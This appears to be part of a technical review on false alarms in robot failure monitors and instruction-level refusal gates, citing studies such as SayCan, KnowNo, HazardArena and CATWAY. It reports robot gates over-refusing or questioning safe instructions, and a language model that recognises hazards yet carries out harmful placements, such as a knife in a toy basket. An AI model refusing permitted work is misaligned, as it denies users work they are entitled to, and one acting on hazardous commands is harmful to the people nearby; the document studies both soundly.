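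The monitors were a net loss for different reasons. The one that checked for a lack of movement detected failures late. A SAFE-style network ranked runs well, but a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5% on new runs, which added 0.50 resets per completed task. A monitor that measured how much π0.5's sampled actions disagreed had a false alarm rate of only 2.3%, within the limit for a perfect detector, but it was still a slight net loss because its detection was imperfect.

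The detection scores were good partly because of differences in run length. Every failure lasted 220 steps and every success was shorter, so counting steps alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers judged the lack-of-movement monitor only on the early part of each run, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Beating random alarms was also weak evidence that the monitor worked, because a deliberately reversed version, which raised alarms when the arm was moving well, incurred a lower penalty than random alarms on all four test sets.

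Changing the response to an alarm helped more than changing the threshold. When alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the main tests no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. With thresholds chosen to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms. Monitors did reduce the cost in some cases with the weakened policy. In one case where 34% of runs failed, the SAFE-style monitor saved 0.043 resets per completed task.

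These results depend on failures doing little harm, and a robot that times out breaks nothing. By the same accounting, if each failure also did damage equivalent to about 0.6 of a reset, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent it, the lack-of-movement monitor would break even with OpenVLA-OFT despite its 7.25% false alarm rate. A broken vase or an injured person would be far worse than that. The study is strong evidence against resetting a robot arm whenever it seems stuck, but it gives no reason to remove a filter that prevents collisions.

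### When recovery is cheap

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) tested a milder response to predicted failures. A small network like SAFE's estimates whether a VLA policy's run will fail. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the arm retraces its recent movement and the unchanged policy tries again from there. A false alarm wastes some time and may undo a good grasp, but nobody has to reset the scene.

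They scored the network on 2,772 recorded runs of π0.5 without interventions, 135 of which had failed. At a threshold of 0.99, the network detected 80% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 2.0%. At 0.90, it detected 96% with a false alarm rate of 6.1%. The looser threshold caught about 22 more failures and wrongly flagged about 108 more successful runs. If c is zero, the looser threshold is worth using only if backtracking rescues a failing run at least five times as often as it breaks a good one. They scored only a sample of the images from each run, so checking continuously may raise more false alarms.

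Landeg and Tambe couldn't measure the rescue and breakage rates from recorded runs, so they also ran the complete system on LIBERO's long tasks, with 2,500 simulated runs per setting. They varied both the threshold and the length of the retreat. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points. Without backtracking, π0.5 succeeded in 94.7% of runs and π0-FAST, a related policy, in 85.3%.

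| Threshold | π0.5, retreat of 50 steps | π0.5, retreat of 50–150 steps | π0-FAST, retreat of 25–100 steps | π0-FAST, retreat of 50–150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.8 | −1.9 | +7.1 | +0.8 |
| 0.95 | +0.3 | −1.7 | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| 0.99 | +1.6 | +0.9 | +5.5 | +4.4 |
| 0.995 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +4.1 | +3.6 |

For π0-FAST, 0.90 was the best of the four thresholds with the shorter retreat and the worst with the longer one. For π0.5, the same threshold helped with the shorter retreat and hurt with the longer one. Landeg and Tambe suggest that long retreats use up the time allowed for the task, which matters most when alarms are frequent. Under the rule, a shorter retreat probably lowers b, so the robot can act on weaker evidence. But the gains don't change smoothly with the threshold, and several of the differences for π0.5 are within the noise.

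Another test supports the idea that the time lost to recovery matters. On MetaWorld, a different set of simulated tasks, retracing the arm's path raised the success rate of SmolVLA, a small policy, by 2.8 points. Putting the arm back instantly, which is possible only in simulation, raised it by 5.7 points. The instant method also restored the arm's position more exactly, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra gain came from saving time.

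The policy's success rate limits what any recovery can add. On one set of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so turning 1% of its successes into failures would outweigh rescuing every failure. On the long tasks, SmolVLA succeeded only 1.6 times per failure, and backtracking helped by 4.0 to 7.4 points at every threshold tested. An intervention that helped the old policy may hurt an improved one, so engineers should measure the monitor's value again after improving the task policy.

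### How people respond to false alarms

Many monitors call a person instead of acting by themselves, and their false alarms can do harm long after the run is over. Researchers who study automation distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting the system while it is silent. In a review of earlier experiments (2012, republished in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems*, 2013), Chen and Barnes report that frequent false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while frequent misses mainly reduce reliance, because operators start checking for themselves. They also cite a meta-analysis which found that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid.

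That figure is not a minimum precision for robot monitors, because when failures are rare, a monitor can classify most runs correctly even if most of its alarms are false.

Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) had forty people each supervise four simulated ground robots while looking for targets, watching gauges and answering messages. A software assistant proposed new routes with 60% or 90% reliability, and its errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others. Their paper, *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, reports that the type of error affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. Operators can therefore perform differently with two assistants that have the same overall reliability, even on tasks the assistants don't do.

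People may also prefer a robot that gives fewer needless warnings. In *See Something, Say Something* (2026), a mobile robot warned people about hazards and adapted its warnings to the context. It raised fewer unnecessary alarms than a version with fixed priorities, and 78% of participants preferred it. The participants only watched the robot, so the study did not measure whether people would comply with its warnings.

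False alarms don't always damage trust more than misses do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most studies that found they do used difficult detection tasks, in which people couldn't easily see the system's mistakes. In one experiment with easily visible errors, misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust. The consequences may matter too, since a train that brakes for a harmless object loses time, while one that misses a person on the track may kill them. Designers often prefer false alarms to misses for this reason. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes mine-detection systems that flag many harmless objects in order to miss few mines, which may lead operators to trust and use them less.

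A more sensitive threshold can prevent fewer failures if the extra false alarms make people respond less often. Suppose the alarms from the π0.5 failure predictor went to a person who had to stop the arm. At the stricter threshold, about two-thirds of the alarms on the recorded runs were correct. If the person responded to 90% of them, 72% of failing runs would be stopped. At the looser threshold, the network detected more failures, but fewer than half the alarms were correct. If the person then responded to only 70% of them, 67% of failing runs would be stopped. These response rates are invented, and a team relying on human operators would have to measure them on its own robot.

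## Refusing whole instructions

A robot that takes written or spoken commands can also refuse a command before it moves. An instruction-level gate runs once, when the command arrives, and determines whether the task policy may start. Because it runs only once per task, the chance of a false alarm doesn't build up over hundreds of steps, but each false alarm prevents the robot from doing any of the task.

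A gate may have four reasons for holding the robot back, and each can be mistaken in its own way.

| Reason | Example | Why the robot should not start | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot cannot do it | Put the chair inside the mug | A chair does not fit in a mug | The robot underrates its skill and refuses to lift a cup that it could lift |
| False premise | Open the refrigerator door | The kitchen has no refrigerator | The camera overlooks an object that is there |
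| Ambiguity | Place the bowl in the microwave | There are two bowls, one of them metal | The robot asks which of two identical bowls to use |
| Hazard | Put the knife in the toy basket | A child may reach in and get cut | The robot refuses to put the knife on a cutting board |

The chair example comes from *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robot agents decline instructions when they should. The other examples come from studies described below. The robot should ask a clarifying question when the instruction is ambiguous and refuse in the other three cases.

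People also care about the reason a robot gives for refusing. Zhu and Williams asked participants which response they preferred when a command was both beyond a robot's capacity and against a norm. The results suggest that the robot should always mention the norm when it rejects such a command. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) assumes that the person who gave a command can override the robot's objection. An override limits the harm from a false alarm, but it also lets people overrule a correct refusal.

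### Estimating whether a skill will succeed

In 2022, a value function could already tell a robot what it was able to do. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan, a system that ran a mobile kitchen robot with a library of short skills such as "pick up the sponge". A language model scored how useful each skill would be as the next step of an instruction. A value function, trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from the current state. SayCan multiplied the two:

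score = usefulness of the skill for the instruction × estimated chance that the skill succeeds

The robot executed the skill with the highest score, added it to the plan and repeated the calculation until the language model chose "done". This value indicates only whether the robot can finish a skill, so unlike a safety value, it doesn't measure danger.

Suppose someone tells the robot about a spilled drink, and two skills are available. The numbers are invented.

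| Skill | Usefulness | Estimated chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Go to the table | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

The robot picks up the sponge if the value function correctly estimates its chance of success at 0.70. If the function wrongly estimates 0.30, the sponge's score drops to 0.18 and the robot goes to the table without it. Any estimate below about 0.40 has the same effect. SayCan always chooses some skill, so the underestimate leads to a wrong step rather than a refusal. If the designer added a rule to refuse any request whose most useful skill had an estimated chance of success below 50%, the same underestimate would cause a false alarm.

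Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It planned 84% of them correctly, compared with 67% when the language model chose alone. The gain was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, where the value function raised correct plans from 18% to 64%. Most of the failures on those 11 came from wrong value estimates. Across all instructions, the value function caused 35% of the errors and the language model 65%. The 35% does not separate estimates that blocked a feasible skill from those that approved an impossible one.

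Later planners added feedback from success detectors and people to identify failed skills. VLA policies then merged the planner and the skills into one network, which usually has no separate estimate of success that a gate could use.

### Asking for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal calibration to decide when a robot that is unsure what a person wants should ask. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If one option remains, the robot executes it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

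Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.70 and the metal bowl 0.20. With a threshold of 0.25, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave, but at 0.15 both bowls remain, so the robot asks.

The researchers set the threshold on 400 labelled scenarios so that the correct option stays in the set at a chosen rate, such as 85%. The robot then completes at least 85% of tasks, provided that the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. Both are strong assumptions. KnowNo addresses ambiguity, and its guarantee does not cover cases where the robot cannot do what it planned or where an object mentioned in the text is missing from the room.

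The guarantee also doesn't limit the help rate, which is how often the robot asks for help. KnowNo's caution raises that rate, and every needless question is a false alarm that takes up a person's time.

| Setting | Method | Correct plans | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot | No help | 62% | 0% |
| Kitchen robot | Uncalibrated set | 87% | 81% of instructions |
| Kitchen robot | KnowNo | 87% | 67% of instructions |
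| Sorting food on a table | No help | 41% | 0% |
| Sorting food on a table | Uncalibrated set | 76% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting food on a table | KnowNo | 76% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |

With KnowNo, the robot asked for help less often than with the uncalibrated method for the same share of correct plans, but it still asked often. In the kitchen, the model's top option was right for 62% of instructions, so help could have corrected at most 38% of the plans. The robot asked for help with about 67% of instructions, so for roughly 29% it asked even though its first choice was right. Some of those questions were still reasonable, since a robot that guesses between two bowls will be right half the time by luck.

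A weaker language model makes the robot ask for help more often, just as a noisier score makes a calibrated filter refuse more safe actions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, the help rate rose from 67% to 86%, while the share of correct plans stayed at 87%.

### Policies that start whatever the instruction

A VLA policy without a gate may never refuse. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six policies in a simulated LIBERO kitchen with ten possible tasks. They counted the robot as holding still only if its arm moved less than 5 cm, touched nothing and completed no task.

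Two versions of GR00T, NVIDIA's VLA policy, received impossible commands such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The robot did not hold still in any of the 400 episodes. It completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks, none of which had been requested, in 61% of episodes with one version and 73% with the other. Commands that named missing objects, tested on only one version, had much the same effect.

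The policies did respond to language. When the researchers gave the two versions the instruction for a different feasible task in the same kitchen, the policies completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. The instruction determined which task the robot did but did not affect whether it started. Even with an empty instruction, all six policies moved in every episode. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which pair every instruction with a demonstrated movement and contain no examples in which the robot should wait.

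The researchers then tested a gate that needs no further training. When a command arrives, the policy generates two short action sequences from the same camera images, one for the command and one for an empty instruction. If the difference between them is below a threshold, the gate treats the command as containing no task and holds the arm still for the whole episode. Policies like these use random noise to produce their actions, so two sequences differ slightly even for the same command. The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these random differences.

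On five of the six policies, the gate wrongly held the arm still for 0–5% of valid commands and stopped at least 96% of episodes with an empty, vague or nonsense instruction. On π0.5, it wrongly held 22% of valid commands, and task success fell from 96.0% to 73.5%. It also let through 34% of episodes with the nonsense instruction "xxx". The false alarms on π0.5 fell mainly on three tasks, including the one the policy most often performed with no instruction. A valid command for that task produces almost the same movement as an empty one, so the gate can't distinguish them.

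The gate has low false alarm rates, but the researchers tested it only on valid, empty, vague and nonsense inputs, so there is no evidence that it would stop an impossible command. It probably would not stop many, because it detects whether a command changes the robot's first movement, and an impossible command such as "eat the cream cheese" may well do that by sending the arm towards the cheese.

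Two other remedies were weaker. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the policies, and it cut SmolVLA's success rate on valid commands from 75.5% to 1.0%. Training GR00T to hold still on empty, vague and random inputs prevented it from completing any task on them, with almost no loss on valid commands. But the retrained policies still started every time a command named a missing object, and completed some other task in 66–70% of those episodes. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, which is much easier than checking whether the robot can do what the text describes.

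### Asking the model before it moves

A model can identify an instruction as dangerous and still carry it out. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm through a loop that repeatedly prompted it for the next movement. The three instructions, each run five times, were to put unlabelled vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter and a knife in a toy basket.

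The model refused none of the 15 runs. It completed the harmful task in four of them and failed in the other 11 because of problems such as poor grasps. The loop allowed the model to give up only on goals that could not be achieved, and the model never used this option to avoid a hazard. Harm came up in three of 464 calls to the model, always in the first call of a run, and the model then continued with the task.

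Grover then showed the same model the instruction and the starting camera images before any movement, and asked whether it would carry the instruction out. A "no" would stop the run. The model declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of the 15 harmless ones, such as putting a banana on the cat's platter.

The check raised no false alarms in 15 decisions, which is good evidence that it doesn't refuse indiscriminately. As in the Skittles test, though, there are too few cases to show that the false-alarm rate is low. Grover reports a 95% interval of 0% to 20% for that rate, and the miss rate has the same interval.

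Even that interval may be too narrow. The 15 harmless decisions were five repeats of three instructions, and a model will often give the same answer to the same question. If the repeats added no information, the test showed only that three harmless instructions raised no false alarm, and the same method would put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 56%. All three hazards were common knowledge and apparent from the words alone. Grover ran the check on recorded starting images, not in a live loop, so the test could not cover hazards that arise partway through a task.

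The result shows that how a system uses a model affects what it refuses. A separate check may not be the only remedy, since Grover did not test whether a safety reminder in the control loop's instructions would work as well.

### Why tests need matched pairs

A robot that fails to put a knife in a toy basket may have refused the instruction or dropped the knife. A test that contains only hazardous instructions would count both outcomes as safe. It would also give a perfect score to a robot that refused everything, or every instruction containing the word "knife".

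*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each hazardous instruction with safe ones that require the same kind of movement in the same kind of scene. For example, the hazardous instruction is to place a power bank on a cooktop, and a safe one is to place it on a tray. If the robot can place the power bank on the tray but doesn't place it on the cooktop, inability is unlikely to be the reason. If the robot stops placing it on the tray after safety training, the training has probably caused false alarms.

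They also record whether the robot attempts the harmful action, which begins when its gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object, and whether it reaches commitment, when the harmful result is imminent. On the simulated task of inserting an object into a power outlet, the policy NORA completed the action slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but reached commitment more often (62% against 46%). NORA's lower completion rate therefore reflects clumsiness rather than greater safety.

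To teach refusal, the researchers generated movements in which the arm approaches the work area and returns to its starting position before it can do harm. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary demonstrations of safe tasks. They then ran π0 on a real Franka arm for at least 100 trials per condition, using harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for the baby.

| Task family | Safe tasks completed, before | Safe tasks completed, after | Hazards completed, before | Hazards completed, after |
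|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| Inserting into an outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 47.4% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Refusal training almost eliminated the hazards, and average success on safe tasks rose slightly. Success fell by six points for safe handovers to the baby and by seven for safe discarding, but an 18-point rise on safe tasks in the cigarette family offset both falls. Each fall is small enough to be due to chance.

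Completion rates also measure false alarms imprecisely. The arm failed more than half of the safe tasks before the training, and refusing a task it would have failed anyway doesn't change its score. Better handling could also have offset some wrong refusals. The share of safe tasks that the robot attempts would measure false alarms more directly, because a robot that refuses by holding still never reaches the object.

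In simulation, the hazards that remained after refusal training were concentrated in pairs that look and sound alike, such as those in which the robot hands something to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy had partly learned to recognise surface patterns. Such a policy could also refuse a safe instruction that resembles a hazardous one.

They also tested a gate that leaves the policy unchanged. It uses an open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to classify the task as safe or unsafe based on the instruction and the scene, and holds the arm still if the output is "unsafe".

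| Hazard | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 5% | 0% |
| Fire | 33% | 0% |
| Chemical | 13% | 27% |
| Privacy | 0% | 0% |
| Food | 0% | 25% |
| Personal injury | 22% | 7% |
| Property | 0% | 100% |

The judge refused every task that posed a fire hazard, but also a third of the safe tasks paired with them. It caught no hazards to property, such as throwing away a ring. The overall false alarm rate of 14% and miss rate of 17% don't show either problem. Without the camera image, the miss rate fell to 8% but the false alarm rate rose to 25%, presumably because some safe instructions sound dangerous without the context of the scene.

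### Pricing a question

Asking is a less disruptive way for a gate to be cautious than refusing. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a gate that chooses among executing, asking and refusing by comparing their expected costs. The operator first states how bad each response would be for each kind of instruction. *CATWAY* counts an instruction as "infeasible" if it is beyond the robot's abilities or names a missing object.

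| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A needless question about a clear instruction costs 1 and a needless refusal costs 4, so this table prices two kinds of false alarm separately. The gate estimates the probability p of each condition and picks the response with the lowest expected cost. With these costs, the rule is:

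- execute if p(clear) > 5 · p(ambiguous) + 2 · p(infeasible) + 18 · p(unsafe)
- refuse if 4 · p(infeasible) + 5 · p(unsafe) > 3
- otherwise ask

Suppose an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear, 4% of being ambiguous and 6% of being unsafe. The expected loss is 1.40 for executing it, 1.02 for asking and 3.72 for refusing, so the robot asks. If the chance of it being unsafe falls to 3% and the chance of it being clear rises to 93%, the expected loss is 0.80 for executing and 0.99 for asking, so the robot executes the instruction.

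The rule depends on accurate probabilities. CATWAY prompts a language model ten times to choose which condition applies, then to rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A small statistical model, fitted to 432 labelled household instructions, converts the answers into calibrated probabilities. Derner tested the gate on 441 other household instructions with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step.

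| Method | Mean cost per instruction | Clear instructions executed |
|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 72% |
| Prompt that states the costs | 0.57 | – |
| Model that writes a plan without a gate | 0.82 | – |
| Prompt that asks directly for a response | 0.83 | 92% |

CATWAY had the lowest mean cost, 0.28, but it questioned or refused 28% of clear instructions, compared with 8% for the direct prompt. CATWAY's false alarms account for at least 0.12 of its mean cost.

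The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions (96 from the household set and 46 from two other settings) with any of the six model configurations. The direct prompt executed one in the same 852 decisions. Almost all of the difference in cost therefore comes from errors other than executed hazards, such as acting on an ambiguous instruction instead of asking. These results give an operator who cares only about executed hazards little reason to accept 20 extra false alarms per 100 clear instructions.

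The test also shows how a small calibration error can make a gate useless. Derner tried a simpler version that used only the ten votes. To allow for the chance that all ten were wrong, it added a small number, fitted to the household data, to the count for each condition. For one configuration of the model Gemma 4, that number was 0.447, so ten votes for "clear" gave a probability of 88.6% for clear and 3.8% for each other condition. The expected cost was then 1.06 for executing and 1.00 for asking, so the gate asked about every clear instruction, however confident the model was.

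Any number below 0.417 would have reversed that decision. On household instructions the caution did little harm, because some unanimous votes were wrong. In the two other settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, all 42 of this model's unanimous votes for "clear" were right, and each led to a needless question. The simple gate's cost in those settings was 0.27 per instruction, compared with 0.09 for the direct prompt and 0.03 for CATWAY, whose additional ratings let it act on a unanimous vote.

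CATWAY's advantage was smaller outside the household. It did significantly better than the three prompt-based methods in all 18 household comparisons, but in only nine of 18 in the other two settings. It also needs eleven model answers per decision, while the prompt-based methods need one. Derner tested only written decisions, so no robot carried out the instructions, and a script supplied the replies to the gate's questions.

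Refusing more often can prevent most hazards, but it can also lead to many more unjustified refusals. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares simulated robots that receive a series of commands, some of them unsafe. A simple rule that refused risky commands made 10.6 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified, and the unsafe share was 26%. A learned policy reduced the unsafe share to 0.5%, but it made 19.2 refusals per episode and only 78% were justified. Unjustified refusals therefore rose from about one per episode to about four.

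The right penalty for a false refusal depends partly on the people who use the robot. Derner cites a user study by Horter and colleagues (2026), which found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses. An operator might respond by raising the penalty for refusing a clear instruction from 4 to 8. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the gate would then refuse it only when the chance that it is unsafe is above 78%, instead of 60%. But the gate would still execute the instruction only when that chance is below about 5%, so it would ask a question in every case that it no longer refuses. To make the robot try more often, the operator would have to raise the penalty for asking or lower the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction.
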